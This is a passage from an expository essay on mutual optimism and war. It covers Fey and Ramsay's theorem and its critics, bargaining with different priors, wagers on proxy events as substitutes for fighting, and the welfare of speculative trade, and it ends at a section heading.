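Fey and Ramsay say that Smith and Stam gave up the common prior because they thought it forces countries that observe the same event to hold the same beliefs. Fey and Ramsay give a counterexample in which two countries watch a third party's war where one side uses a new weapon. There are six possible states of the world, which both countries initially consider equally likely. Both countries observe the same event, *E*.

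| State | Who would win, A or B? | Does *E* occur? | States A cannot tell apart | States B cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Yes | 1 | 1, 3 |
| 2 | A | Yes | 2, 6 | 2, 5, 6 |
| 3 | B | No | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 3 |
| 4 | B | No | 3, 4, 5 | 4 |
| 5 | B | Yes | 3, 4, 5 | 2, 5, 6 |
| 6 | B | Yes | 2, 6 | 2, 5, 6 |

The true state is 2. A knows that the state is 2 or 6, and B knows that it is 2, 5 or 6. *E* occurs in all of these states, so both countries know that it has occurred. A would win in one of the two states it considers possible, so it puts its chance of winning at 1/2. B puts A's chance at 1/3, because A would win in one of the three states that B considers possible.

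New evidence does not always bring the two countries' estimates closer together. If both learn that the state is not 6, A becomes certain that it would win, while B moves only to 1/2. In a variant of the example, both countries start at 1/3, but they disagree after learning that the state is not 3, with estimates of 1/3 and 1/2. If they keep learning, however, their estimates will eventually agree.

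The estimates can differ because they are not common knowledge. B thinks the state may be 5, in which A would know it was going to lose. If A could prove to B that its estimate is 1/2, B would rule out state 5 and move to 1/2 as well. A's word would not be enough, because in state 5 A would also want B to believe that A's estimate is 1/2.

The example answers the claim about beliefs, but it does not produce a war. Fey and Ramsay themselves say the real difficulty for a common-prior account is that rational parties with a common prior will not enter a costly war when it is common knowledge that one of them must lose and that a better settlement exists. They doubt that the states in Smith and Stam's model would fight if they had a common prior.

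In their reply, Smith and Stam defend different priors as a useful way to study how rational actors might settle their disagreements during a war. This is a fair defence of the model as an account of how wars end, but the model's account of how they begin still takes the disagreement as given.

### War as a losing bet

Compared with splitting the 100 points equally, a winner-take-all war is a 50-point bet at even odds, with a 10-point fee for each side. The two sides' gains and losses always add up to −20. Parties with a common prior would refuse such a bet even without the fee, if it were common knowledge that both wanted it.

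*Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) illustrates this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, and each also pays a cost of less than 1/6. A player who thinks only about her own die will play with a 4, 5 or 6. But if Bob plays only with a 4 or higher, Alice cannot win with a 4. Once both refuse to play with a 4, neither can win with a 5. If both then play only with a 6, they are sure to tie and lose the cost of playing, so nobody plays.

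Their theorem extends the argument to war. It has the following premises:

- The two countries have a common prior over a finite number of states of the world.
- Each country processes its information rationally, so that its knowledge forms a partition, like the groups of states in the table above.
- In every state, the chances of winning add up to one, the shares in the settlement add up to the whole prize, and war costs both sides something.
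- War happens only if both stand firm. Either country can obtain the settlement instead, whatever the other does.
- The terms of the settlement may depend on the state of the world, but not on how the countries behave in the crisis.
- War is a public event, so both countries know when it is about to happen, and this is common knowledge.

Under these premises, war cannot occur in equilibrium. Let *W* be the set of states in which the countries would fight. Because war is public, any two states that a country cannot tell apart are either both in *W* or both outside it. For each group of states in *W* that A cannot tell apart, A must expect at least as much from war as from the settlement, or it would choose the settlement. The same is then true on average over *W*, so A's average chance of winning is at least its average share in the settlement plus its cost of war. The same holds for B. The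 two countries' chances of winning sum to 1, as do their shares, so adding the two conditions implies that 1 is at least 1 plus the total costs of war, which is impossible.

Fey and Ramsay conclude that mutual optimism is not a coherent explanation of war between rational states, and suggest that historians look for other causes. For instance, the German general Moltke favoured a preventive war in 1914 because he expected Germany to fare worse if it had to fight Russia a year or two later, which Fey and Ramsay read as a commitment problem.

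The theorem also holds for some irrational leaders, such as those who ignore bad news or fail to notice what a missing signal implies, provided that they never rule out the truth and that their errors keep a certain nested structure. In an example where that structure fails, a country would lose in states 1 and 3 and win in state 2. In state 1 it rules out state 3, and in state 3 it rules out state 1, but it never rules out state 2. Its estimate of its chance of winning never falls below 60%, although its true average chance over the three states is 43%. Its opponent correctly expects to win with a probability of 57%. The two estimates add up to 117%, and if the costs of war are low enough, the two sides fight.

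### What the theorem leaves out

Fey and Ramsay acknowledge that the theorem depends critically on the common prior and that different priors may lead to war. If A and B have different priors and each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 60 points from war and 50 from an equal split. Both therefore stand firm, even though each knows exactly what the other believes and why.

Fey and Ramsay also show that any game in which rational players have different priors is equivalent to one in which players share a prior but process information imperfectly, and vice versa, with the same optimal choices in both. They regard the choice between the two descriptions as largely a matter of taste, but prefer to speak of errors in processing information because a difference in priors is left unexplained. The choice matters more to someone trying to prevent a war, because an adviser may be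 able to correct a mistake in reasoning, while neither side has any reason to regard its prior as a mistake.

In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, Slantchev and Tarar (2011) reject the theorem as a test of mutual optimism even when priors are common. They mainly object to the premise that either side can impose the settlement by choosing it. Suppose two sides are dividing 100 points, and both know that each has an even chance of winning a war that would cost each of them 25 points. Each side then expects 25 points from fighting. If the settlement gives A 80 points and B 20, B would rather fight, but A can choose the settlement and B has to accept it. The model rules out war here even though neither side is uncertain about the other's strength, so its peaceful result has nothing to do with what the parties believe.

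In their view, war differs from trade here. Refusing a bet leaves everyone as they were, but a state that refuses to fight may still be attacked, and can prevent this only by offering the other side at least as much as it expects to get from fighting. A trader with a strong hand also wants to look weak so that someone will accept the bet, whereas a state wants to look strong to get better terms, whether its army is strong or weak. Readiness to fight may therefore be a bluff, so an opponent cannot learn from it as easily as Alice learns from Bob's willingness to play.

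Fey and Ramsay argued that if two countries on the brink of war had a hotline between them, one would always want to call with an offer the other would accept. Slantchev and Tarar built a model in which a satisfied country can always make another offer and its opponent cannot attack without its consent. In this model, the satisfied country never concedes anything, because it can keep the peace without doing so.

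In Slantchev and Tarar's preferred model, A makes one offer and B either accepts it or fights. Suppose each side loses 10 points by fighting, and B would win with a probability of 70% if it is strong and 40% if it is weak. Only B knows which it is. A can offer 60 points, which B will accept in either case, or 30, which B will accept only if it is weak. The low offer is better for A if A thinks the chance that B is strong is below 60%. Slantchev and Tarar call A optimistic in that case, and call B optimistic if it is strong. By these definitions, war occurs exactly when both sides are optimistic.

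### If either side can start a war

Fey and Ramsay answered that they had meant their premises as a thought experiment to isolate mutual optimism from other causes, and turned to models in which either side can attack. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), they call a country optimistic if its own information makes war look better than the settlement. In their first example, each country is equally likely to have a new offensive weapon, a defence against it, or neither. The table shows a country's chance of winning.

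| Own equipment | Against weapon | Against defence | Against neither | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | 50% | 30% | 90% | 57% |
| Defence | 70% | 50% | 50% | 57% |
| Neither | 10% | 50% | 50% | 37% |

Suppose peace gives each country 50 points and war takes 5 points from each. A country with the weapon or the defence is then optimistic, because it expects 57 − 5 = 52 points from war. But its decision whether to attack matters only if the other country does not attack. In the only equilibrium, countries with the weapon attack and the others do not. A country with the defence therefore needs to consider only opponents without the weapon. It would expect 50 − 5 = 45 points from fighting them, which is less than 50, so it does not attack. Two countries that have the defence are thus both optimistic and do not fight. A country with the weapon attacks one that has neither, although the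 victim is pessimistic.

In their second example, each country is strong with a probability of two-thirds, and a strong country has a 65% chance of beating a weak one and a 50% chance of beating another strong one. War costs each side 10 points. Even a strong country expects only 55 − 10 = 45 points from war, so nobody is optimistic. One equilibrium is peaceful, but in another every strong country attacks. If a strong A expects a strong B to attack in any case, A's choice matters only when B is weak, and A then expects 65 − 10 = 55 points from war. The probability of war in this equilibrium is 8/9.

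More generally, when either side can start a war over fixed peace terms, some risk of war is unavoidable if even one side might be optimistic. And whenever such a model has an equilibrium with war, the countries also fight in some state of the world where they are not both optimistic. Fey and Ramsay compare this to an office shared by two students. If the light is on when only one student is in, as well as when both are, then the presence of both does not explain why it is on.

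*Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2016) also criticises Slantchev and Tarar's definition of optimism. Under it, A counts as optimistic exactly when A is willing to make risky offers, so the link with war holds by definition. It also implies, oddly, that once A is past this threshold, more optimism makes war less likely. In the example above, A makes the low offer whether it thinks the chance that B is strong is 59% or 10%, but the risk of war is 59% in the first case and 10% in the second. A small amount of private information on A's side also breaks the exact match between optimism and war.

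In the 2016 paper's model, the parties bargain over the terms when both have private information. The paper considers several definitions of mutual optimism, including the absence of any division that both prefer to fighting, and finds that none is both necessary and sufficient for war. Strong countries demand more to show their strength, somewhat weaker ones imitate them, and opponents sometimes fight rather than accept these demands. Under a standard assumption about how the other side interprets unexpected offers, some risk of war remains unless even that side's strongest type would rather give up the whole prize than fight.

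In the 2007 model, private information could not lead to war through mutual optimism, because either side could always choose peace. In the later models private information does lead to war, with or without mutual optimism. But all of these models assume a common prior. Suppose A and B have different priors and no private information, and each puts its own chance of winning at 70%. Then there is only one state, and in it they are mutually optimistic and both prefer war to an equal split. Fey and Ramsay's case against mutual optimism therefore does not extend to optimism that comes from different priors.

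### Disclosure or a wager

When a disagreement comes from private information, the remedy is to share that information. In the six-state example, A could end the disagreement by proving to B what it knows. If A cannot do this safely or credibly, for the reasons Fearon gave, inspections or a trusted mediator might help. A bet would do little, because each side would take the other's acceptance as a sign that the bet is a bad one.

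If the disagreement comes from different priors, disclosure cannot restore the bargaining range, but neither side has a reason to withdraw from a bet when it learns that the other wants it. War is itself a bet that A and B already intend to make, and they lose 20 points by fighting. If they could make a similar bet without fighting, they would keep those points, and each could expect to do better than in a war. An explanation of war by different priors must therefore also show why they did not make such a bet.

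## How a wager can take the place of a fight

A and B each believe they have a 70% chance of winning a war over 100 points, so each would bet on its own victory. But if they keep the peace, nobody will learn who would have won, so no contract can depend on the answer. They therefore need to base the division of the points on a *proxy event*, an event other than the fight itself, such as a weapons test, an election or, between AI systems, a simulated war. Suppose that an outside authority makes the loser of the bet pay, that neither side can influence the event, and that both are risk-neutral.

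### What a wager on a proxy event is worth

Let *s*<sub>1</sub> be the probability, in side 1's opinion, that the event will favour side 1. Let *s*<sub>2</sub> be the probability, in side 2's opinion, that it will favour side 2. Side 1 receives a share *a* of the prize if the event favours it and a share *b* if it does not, and side 2 receives the rest. Each side works out its expected share from its own beliefs:

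- Side 1 expects *s*<sub>1</sub>*a* + (1 − *s*<sub>1</sub>)*b*, which equals *b* + *s*<sub>1</sub>(*a* − *b*).
- Side 2 expects *s*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *b*) + (1 − *s*<sub>2</sub>)(1 − *a*), which equals 1 − *a* + *s*<sub>2</sub>(*a* − *b*).

Together they expect

1 + (*s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub> − 1)(*a* − *b*).

In a fixed division *a* equals *b*, so the two expected shares add up to 1. If the sides disagree in their own favour (*s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub> > 1) and side 1 gets more when the event favours it (*a* > *b*), the expected shares add up to more than 1, and the total grows with the difference between *a* and *b*. If the sides have only the prize to divide, that difference is largest when the winner takes everything, and the total is then *s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub>.

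On a graph with side 1's expected share on the horizontal axis and side 2's on the vertical axis, the fixed divisions form a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The winner-takes-all wager is the point (*s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub>), which lies above that line if *s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub> > 1. If side 1 needs more than *s*<sub>1</sub>, the contract can guarantee it a minimum share by raising *b*. As *b* rises from 0 to 1, the point moves in a straight line to (1, 0). If side 2 needs more than *s*<sub>2</sub>, *a* can fall from 1 to 0 instead, which moves the point in a straight line to (0, 1). These two lines form a frontier with a corner at (*s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub>). Peace is possible exactly when the point whose coordinates are the two sides' fighting values lies on or under the frontier.

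In the 100-point dispute, each side values fighting at 60 points. The table compares fighting with a wager when both sides are equally confident about the proxy event.

| Each side's estimate that the event favours it | Value of a winner-takes-all wager to each | Smallest gap between winner's and loser's points that keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | none is enough |
| 55% | 55 | none is enough |
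| 60% | 60 | 100 |
| 65% | 65 | 67 |
| 70% | 70 | 50 |

If each side thinks it has a 65% chance of winning the wager, a split of 90 points for the winner and 10 for the loser is worth 62 points to each, so neither has to risk everything for peace. The sides also don't have to disagree about the proxy as much as they do about the war. Each saves 10 points by not fighting, so a 60% chance of winning all 100 points in a wager is worth as much to it as a 70% chance of winning them in a war.

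A wager may fail to replace the fight even when *s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub> exceeds the sum of the fighting values. Suppose A thinks it has a 95% chance of winning the war and B thinks it has a 45% chance. Their fighting values are 85 and 35, which again add up to 120. If each side thinks the proxy event has a 65% chance of favouring it, a contract worth 85 to A must give A everything if the event favours A and 57 points if it does not. B then expects only 28 points from the contract, less than its fighting value of 35, so it prefers to fight.

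The economist Muhamet Yildiz points out in *Bargaining with Optimism* (2010) that, in the simplest model of a dispute, costly disagreement is Pareto optimal when no settlement satisfies both sides. The sides have no better plan given their beliefs, but a wager gives them one. Pareto optimal contracts between parties with different beliefs already tend to contain such bets, and *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) suggests that making them explicit could help negotiations succeed.

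To choose terms on the frontier, the sides need to know each other's estimates, but each may misstate its own to get better odds. The online post *Even Odds* gives a formula for friendly bets of up to *d* dollars. If Alice thinks a statement is true with probability *p* and Bob thinks it is false with probability *q*, Alice stakes *d*(*p*² − (1 − *q*)²) and Bob stakes *d*(*q*² − (1 − *p*)²). Each then expects the same gain, and neither can improve it by misreporting. But the formula keeps the stakes small. If A and B start with 50 points each and both report 65%, each stakes only 15 points and values the arrangement at 54.5 points, which is not enough to prevent the war.

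### Three kinds of disagreement

A and B can bet on an event that has nothing to do with their dispute, because the derivation doesn't require a connection between the event and the war. Suppose A gives a 65% chance that the price of wheat will rise next year and B gives a 65% chance that it will fall. They can divide a disputed province according to the price of wheat, and each will value the arrangement at 65 points. Finding such an event is difficult, since two governments that disagree strongly about their armies may have similar views on wheat.

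They are more likely to disagree about an event correlated with the fight, such as whether A's untried weapon works. A puts the chance at five in six and B at one in six. If they let a public test of the weapon decide the division, each believes it has an 83% chance of winning the wager. That is more than the 70% each gives itself in the war, because the war also depends on luck. A gap of 30 points is now enough. If A gets 65 points when the weapon works and 35 when it does not, each side expects 60.

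They could also hold the test first and bargain afterwards. If the weapon works, both sides put A's chance of winning at 80%, and any division that gives A between 70 and 90 points avoids a fight. If it fails, they put A's chance at 20%, and the range is 10 to 30. If they expect to settle in the middle of the range, with A getting 80 or 20 points, each side expects 70 points before the test. Agreeing to the test therefore amounts to an unwritten wager.

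The hardest case is when A and B disagree only about the outcome of the fight. They might agree on what every test, exercise and inspection would show, but not on which army would hold together in a long war. For every event they could observe in peacetime, *s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub> then equals 1, so the frontier is the straight line of fixed divisions and no wager improves on it. They can still look for a substitute that resembles the war closely enough that they would disagree about its outcome too.

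### Substitutes for the fight

Ponsati and Sanchez-Pages (2010) argue in *Optimism and commitment* that power is so hard to observe and measure that the parties typically learn their strength only by fighting. A limited contest between small forces might reveal some of that strength with less harm.

Suppose A thinks there is a five in six chance that its army is steady, B thinks there is a one in six chance, and steadiness affects the war as much as the untried weapon did. If A has an 80% chance of winning the limited contest with a steady army and a 20% chance otherwise, each side gives itself a 70% chance of winning it. A winner-takes-all wager on the contest is then worth 70 points to each side, before the cost of the contest. Both gain if the contest costs each of them less than the 10 points they would lose in the war. But small engagements may depend more on luck. If A's chances are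 65% with a steady army and 35% otherwise, each side gives itself only a 60% chance. Before the cost of the contest, the wager is then worth exactly as much to each side as the war, so any cost makes it worse than the war.

A limited battle can also change the balance between the sides. Ponsati and Sanchez-Pages cite earlier work in which battles make the parties more realistic but also let them gain a bargaining advantage. In their own model, which assumes a common prior, a side may capture a landmark such as an oil field and then make a claim that it cannot withdraw until the other side drives it out. Suppose the sides are equally strong, each round of fighting reduces the value of the prize by 10%, and a claim has a 50% chance of surviving each round. Their equations then imply that the opponent will surrender to a claim of up to about 59% of the prize but will fight on against a larger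 one. A contest is therefore a safer substitute for war if the winner gains only what the wager promises, and not an advantage it can use to demand more.

Inspections and other tests of strength are less destructive than battles, and they are most useful when the sides have private information. In *Conflict and the Social Contract*, Bester and Wärneryd (2006) study two sides that share a common prior but each privately know their own strength. They find that if fighting destroys too little, no contract based on the sides' reports of their strength can guarantee peace. Suppose each side is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong side has a 90% chance of beating a weak one, and equally strong sides have even chances. A strong side that doesn't know its opponent's strength then puts its chance of winning at 70%. By their formula, a contract can guarantee peace only if war destroys at least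 29% of the prize.

An inspection can also expose a military plan, a danger Japan faced in 1904. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes a hypothetical solution. Each country's general inspects the other's bases, the two negotiate the result of the war, and a pill then makes them forget what they saw. Neither side could then break off the talks and use what it had learned.

An inspection can still help sides with different priors if they disagree beforehand about what the inspectors will find, because they can then use the report as the proxy event for a bet.

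The same condition applies to arbitration and expert judgement. Suppose a panel of military historians will estimate A's chance of winning, and A will receive that percentage of the prize and B the rest. If A expects an estimate of 65% and B expects one of 35%, each values the arrangement at 65 points. But a party can be confident without expecting others to agree. If A knows that its optimism comes from its own prior, it may expect neutral experts to put its chance at 50%. If B expects the same, the arrangement is worth 50 points to each, and both reject it as they would an equal split.

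The rule for dividing the prize also matters. Suppose a panel of experts will determine whether the untried weapon works. If the panel divides the prize in proportion to each side's chance of winning, A gets 80 or 20 points, and each side expects 70. If it awards everything to the side with the better chance, each side expects 83. Yildiz describes research by Andreoni and Madoff in which winner-takes-all rulings magnify optimism and make settlements before the ruling less likely. When the ruling replaces a war, the added optimism is useful because it makes each side value the arbitration more highly.

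### Side bets with other wealth

The two expected shares can add up to more than *s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub> if the sides also stake wealth of their own. The formula still holds, but *a* can now exceed 1 and *b* can fall below 0. When each side put its chance of winning the wager at 55%, a wager for the prize alone was worth only 55 points to each. If each side also stakes 50 points of its own, the winner gains 150 and the loser loses 50. Each side then expects 0.55 × 150 − 0.45 × 50 = 60 points, the same as it expects from war. If each stakes 100 points instead, each expects 65.

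With no limit on the stakes, any disagreement, however small, could in theory support a bet large enough to prevent a fight. If each side gave itself a 51% chance in a bet on a football match, each would have to stake another 450 points to bring its expected gain to 60. *Social learning via actions in bandit environments* (2022), which models people experimenting with a new technology, assumes that they can't make such bets, because the bets could grow without limit. *Contract theory in a VUCA world* (2018) examines an extreme case in which no scenario seems possible to both parties. A contract can then promise one party any sum in the scenarios that the other rules out, so the only limit on the gain is how much satisfaction money can bring.

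A side bet prevents a war only if the sides would have to give up the bet to fight. If A and B can bet on football whether or not they fight, they may do both, so the contract must cancel the bet if either side attacks.

Limited wealth caps the gains from a wager. Baliga and Sjöström (2013) explain in *Bargaining and War* that war can occur even under complete information if one side cannot transfer enough, for instance because its current output is too small. In the example above, two sides with estimates of 55% and only 30 points of their own could raise the value of the wager to 58 each, but would still fight.

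Risk aversion lowers the ceiling further. Suppose A and B each have 100 points of their own, and each values an extra point half as much when it has twice as many. If each believes it has a 70% chance of winning a war, the war is worth about as much to each as a certain gain of 52 points, not 60. Both still prefer war to an equal split. A winner-takes-all wager that each believes it has a 65% chance of winning is worth about 57, so both prefer it to war. But if each believes its chance is only 55%, the best wager gives 65 points to the winner and 35 to the loser and is worth about 51, slightly less than war. Larger stakes would make it worse. If the sides were neutral to risk, they could use the same 100 points of outside wealth to make a wager at 55% worth 65 points, compared with 60 for war.

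Risk aversion therefore makes both wagers and wars less attractive. If A and B were more risk-averse than in this example, they would prefer an equal split to war and would not need a wager.

### A bet on the fight itself

The most obvious bet for two optimistic sides is on who would win the war, but only fighting can settle that bet, so it gives each side another reason to fight.

Suppose A and B each bet 20 points on winning the war, and the bet is called off if there is no war. Each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, so each expects to gain 8 points from the bet. This raises the value each places on fighting from 60 points to 68. The proxy wager no longer prevents the war, because it is worth only 65 points.

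Such a bet can cause a war between sides that would otherwise have settled. If each side gives itself a 55% chance of winning, its fighting value is 45, and both prefer an equal split to war. A bet on the war adds a tenth of the stake to each side's fighting value, so if each stakes 60 points, both values rise to 51 and no fixed division satisfies both sides. Litigants sometimes sign a comparable agreement, under which the defendant pays a high amount after losing and a low amount otherwise, but they still have to go through the trial.

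A proxy wager doesn't have this effect if the event will also happen in peacetime and the contract is void once either side attacks, because the winner then collects only if the sides don't fight.

### When optimism delays agreement

So far A and B have had to choose between a settlement and a war. They may also keep negotiating, and each may hope for better terms later. Yildiz has studied whether this optimism causes wasteful delay.

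In *Bargaining without a Common Prior*, Yildiz models bargaining in which chance decides who makes each offer. Making an offer is an advantage, because the other side will accept less than half if refusing would waste part of the prize. The two sides have different priors about who will make future offers, and each knows what the other believes.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 points today and 60 tomorrow, and becomes worthless after that. Each side is certain that it will make tomorrow's offer. Whoever makes that offer can take all 60 points, because the other side has nothing to gain by refusing. Both therefore demand at least 60 of today's 100 points, so they cannot agree, and tomorrow one of them gets 60 and the other gets nothing.

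If the negotiation can last longer, the result changes. Suppose the prize falls from 100 points to 60, 36 and then 21.6 over four days before it becomes worthless, and each side is always certain that it will make all the remaining offers. On the third day they would not agree, because each would expect to take all 21.6 points on the fourth, and only 36 are available. On the second day, the side making the offer must therefore give the other 21.6 of the 60 points and can keep 38.4. On the first day, each side expects to get 38.4 points by waiting. These demands total 76.8 of the 100 points available, so the two sides agree at once.

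Yildiz proves this more generally for two sides who don't learn from earlier offers. If both know that they will remain optimistic for long enough, they agree immediately. Lasting optimism leaves only a narrow range of future terms that both sides could accept, so the right to make an offer is worth little and isn't worth waiting for. Ali (2006) shows that among more than two parties, even lasting optimism can cause some delay. A nearby deadline has a stronger effect. In *Bargaining with Optimism*, Yildiz reports that optimistic parties may wait until the last moment and lose about half of the prize.

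The theorem on immediate agreement concerns optimism about one's share in a future agreement, which the other side must accept. It doesn't cover optimism about winning a war, because a side can fight without the other's consent. Yildiz gives an example in which each side is sure that it can soon leave the talks with a large gain while the other would get nothing by leaving. If that gain is 60 points tomorrow and a day's delay reduces its value by 10%, each side demands 54 points today. The two demands can't both be met, however many further rounds of talks the sides allow. If their optimism persists, they break off the talks.

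Optimism can also cause delay when the sides expect to learn. In Yildiz (2004), *Waiting to Persuade*, each side waits because it believes that coming events will prove it right and persuade the other to accept its terms. Suppose each side puts its chance of making any given offer at 80%, and holds this belief as firmly as if it had already seen ten offers, eight of them its own. If the prize shrinks by 1% a round, Yildiz's equations imply that they settle after 11 rounds, having lost about a tenth of it. Both know this date from the start. They are still optimistic when they settle, since their estimates of their own chances add up to about 129%, but they now learn so slowly that waiting is no longer worthwhile. If the prize shrinks by 5% a round, they agree immediately. If it shrinks very slowly, they can wait for an arbitrarily long time.

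While they wait, the two sides are in effect betting on the evidence to come, and they lose value through the delay. They could avoid this loss by signing a contract today whose terms depend on the same evidence. *Bargaining over Risky Assets* (Yildiz, 2002) shows that if the parties can share their risks and bet on every event about which they disagree, immediate agreement is always an equilibrium, as long as they take turns making offers and each offer expires at once. Earlier theories in which optimism causes delay implicitly ruled out such bets.

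In his example, two risk-averse owners are each nearly certain that tomorrow's news will favour their own asset. If they can trade only shares in the assets, they wait for the news, because no trade today would give both of them as much satisfaction as they expect from waiting (4 units for one and about 4.24 for the other). If they can bet, they agree today that the owner whose asset the news favours will take both assets, and each expects 4.5 units. They must sign before the news arrives, because the loser would have no reason to accept those terms afterwards.

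## Speculative trade and whether its gains are real

When A and B replace a war with a wager, each expects to do better than by fighting. But their expected shares add up to more than the 100 points available, so they cannot both be right. People who bet against each other in financial markets are in the same position, and economists disagree about whether to count their expected gains.

### When a share sells for more than anyone thinks it will pay

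Suppose the restaurant issues shares that will each pay 3 euros if the next two seasons both go well, 2 euros if only one does and 1 euro if neither does. Anna and Ben both give the first season a 50% chance of going well. Ben gives the second season the same chance whatever happens in the first. Anna thinks seasons come in streaks, so she gives the second season a 90% chance after a good one and a 10% chance after a bad one. Today both expect a share to pay 2 euros on average.

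After a good first season, Anna will value a share at 2.90 euros and Ben will value it at 2.50. After a bad one, Anna will value it at 1.10 and Ben at 1.50. If many investors think like Anna and many like Ben, the more optimistic group will bid the price up to its own estimate, which is 2.90 after a good season and 1.50 after a bad one. Anyone who buys a share today can therefore expect to resell it for 2.20 on average. Competition among buyers raises today's price to 2.20, although nobody expects the share to pay more than 2.

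This example adapts one from Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*. The idea goes back to Harrison and Kreps (1978), *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, which calls investors speculative if they will pay more for a stock they can resell than for one they must keep forever. In that paper's example, a stock pays a dividend of 1 or nothing each period, and two classes of investors disagree about how one dividend affects the chance of the next. After a period without a dividend, the first class would pay at most 1.33 to hold the stock forever and the second at most 1.45, but the stock sells for 1.85. After a dividend, the two values are 1.22 and 1.91, and the stock sells for 2.08.

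The result depends on a ban on *short selling* (borrowing a share, selling it and buying it back later). Without the ban, Ben could sell borrowed shares for 2.90 after a good season, expecting them to pay only 2.50, and such sales would lower the price. Harrison and Kreps expect some speculation to remain even then, though in a less visible form. They also assume that investors are risk-neutral, that each class has enough money to buy all the stock, and that everyone correctly foresees the price in every future situation.

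A high price by itself only moves money from buyers to sellers, but it can lead to waste. In the version by Brunnermeier and colleagues, the firm decides how much to invest, and each extra unit of capacity lowers the return on all the others. With the numbers above, a firm that maximises its market value builds 10% more capacity than would maximise its expected earnings. The owners know this, but each expects to sell before the loss appears.

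### New assets and larger bets

Financial assets can also reduce risk. A farmer who fears a low price for grain and a baker who fears a high one can protect each other by fixing the price in advance. In *Speculation and Risk Sharing with New Financial Assets*, Simsek (2012) studies what happens when people who trade such contracts also disagree. He divides the average variance of traders' wealth into the part that would remain if they all had the same beliefs and the part that comes from their bets. A new asset can only lower the first part, because it gives people another way to share risks, and can only raise the second, even if everyone agrees about the new asset.

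Suppose two traders disagree about the Swiss franc but agree about the euro. Half of the franc's variance comes from events in Switzerland, and half from events that also move the euro. If they can trade only francs, they must accept both kinds of risk to bet on Switzerland. Once they can trade euros too, the one who buys francs can sell euros and cancel the shared half. Because each franc bet now carries less risk, by Simsek's equations both traders double their bets on the franc, and the variance that results from betting also doubles.

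Trade raises total risk only if the traders disagree enough relative to the risks they have to share. Simsek tests this on Athanasoulis and Shiller's proposal for assets that would pay according to the national incomes of the G7 countries. If everyone agreed about future growth, a full set of these assets would lower the standard deviation of yearly consumption from 2.46% of average income to 2.13%. But the assets would raise total risk if the spread of traders' forecasts were just 2% of the standard deviation of a country's yearly income shocks. Among professional forecasters of US growth, the corresponding figure is about 25%. Some of that spread may come from private information, but private information would have to account for nearly all of the spread to reverse the result.

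Simsek's traders dislike variance, agree on how variable each asset is, and disagree only about its average payment. They can also borrow and sell short without limit, so the result doesn't depend on the short-selling ban that Harrison and Kreps need.

The model also includes a market maker who designs the assets and whose profit rises with the gains traders expect from them. The most profitable assets minimize average risk when traders share the same beliefs, but maximize it when they disagree strongly enough.

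### Who ends up with the money

If people keep betting, wealth moves toward those with more accurate beliefs. Suppose 60% of new restaurants survive their first year. Anna believes the figure is 60%, Ben believes it is 40%, and neither changes their mind. They start with 100 euros each and bet on one new restaurant every year. Each values an extra euro half as much when they have twice as much money.

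In the first year they bet 20 euros at even odds. Each survival multiplies the ratio of Anna's wealth to Ben's by 1.5 (60% divided by 40%), and each closure divides it by 1.5. After ten restaurants, six of which survive, Anna has 2.25 times as much as Ben. After a hundred, sixty of which survive, she has more than 3,000 times as much, and Ben has about 6 cents left, even though he expected to gain each year.

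Blume and Easley (2006) prove in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that in any Pareto optimal allocation, only people's beliefs and patience determine who still has a share of total consumption in the long run. If all are equally patient, those who learn by Bayes' rule from a prior that does not exclude the truth do better than those who don't. Among such learners, those with fewer unknown quantities to estimate have an advantage. More patience can make up for less accurate beliefs.

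The result requires complete markets, in which people can bet on every event. In incomplete markets, attitudes to risk also matter, and people with less accurate beliefs may survive. The result also does not apply to two states that divide a province once, because a single bet can easily reward the worse forecaster. When decisions are repeated, a policy that two parties share can similarly shift influence to the better predictor.

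### Do both sides of a bet gain?

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) compares two trades. Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice likes apples twice as much as bananas and Bob likes bananas twice as much as apples, so she trades her banana for his apple. Ann and Bill each have a dollar. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks there is a one-third chance. They bet their dollars on it, and each expects to end up with $1.33.

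In the standard economic model, these are the same trade, with a dollar payable if oil is expensive in place of the apple and a dollar payable if it is cheap in place of the banana. Both lead to a Pareto optimal outcome. But Alice and Bob can both be right about which fruit they prefer, whereas Ann and Bill cannot both be right about oil. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called agreement like Ann and Bill's *spurious unanimity*, because the parties want the same thing for contradictory reasons.

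*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives a more troubling example, in which two men agree to a duel because each is confident that he will win. Suppose each counts victory as a gain of 1 and death as a loss of 9, and gives himself a 95% chance of winning. Each then expects to gain 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, so the duel is an improvement by the usual Pareto standard. But one man will gain 1 and the other will lose 9, so under any shared belief about who will win, their expected gains would add up to −8.

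Gilboa and colleagues argue that society need not endorse such a choice. They would require society to follow a unanimous preference only when everyone also agrees on the relevant probabilities. They show that this weaker requirement implies that society's probabilities should be a weighted average of individuals' probabilities, and its utilities a weighted average of their utilities. If the two duellists' beliefs are weighted equally, the average gives each a 50% chance of winning, and the duel is a bad idea under that belief.

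Agreement on probabilities can be misleading too. Suppose a safe opens only if two hidden coins match, and Anna has seen one coin and Ben the other. Both say there is a 50% chance that it will open, and both would pay 40 euros for a ticket that pays 100 if it does. But if the coins differ, Anna and Ben could learn that the ticket is worthless by telling each other what they saw. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises this objection and calls such cases "complementary ignorance".

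### Two stricter tests

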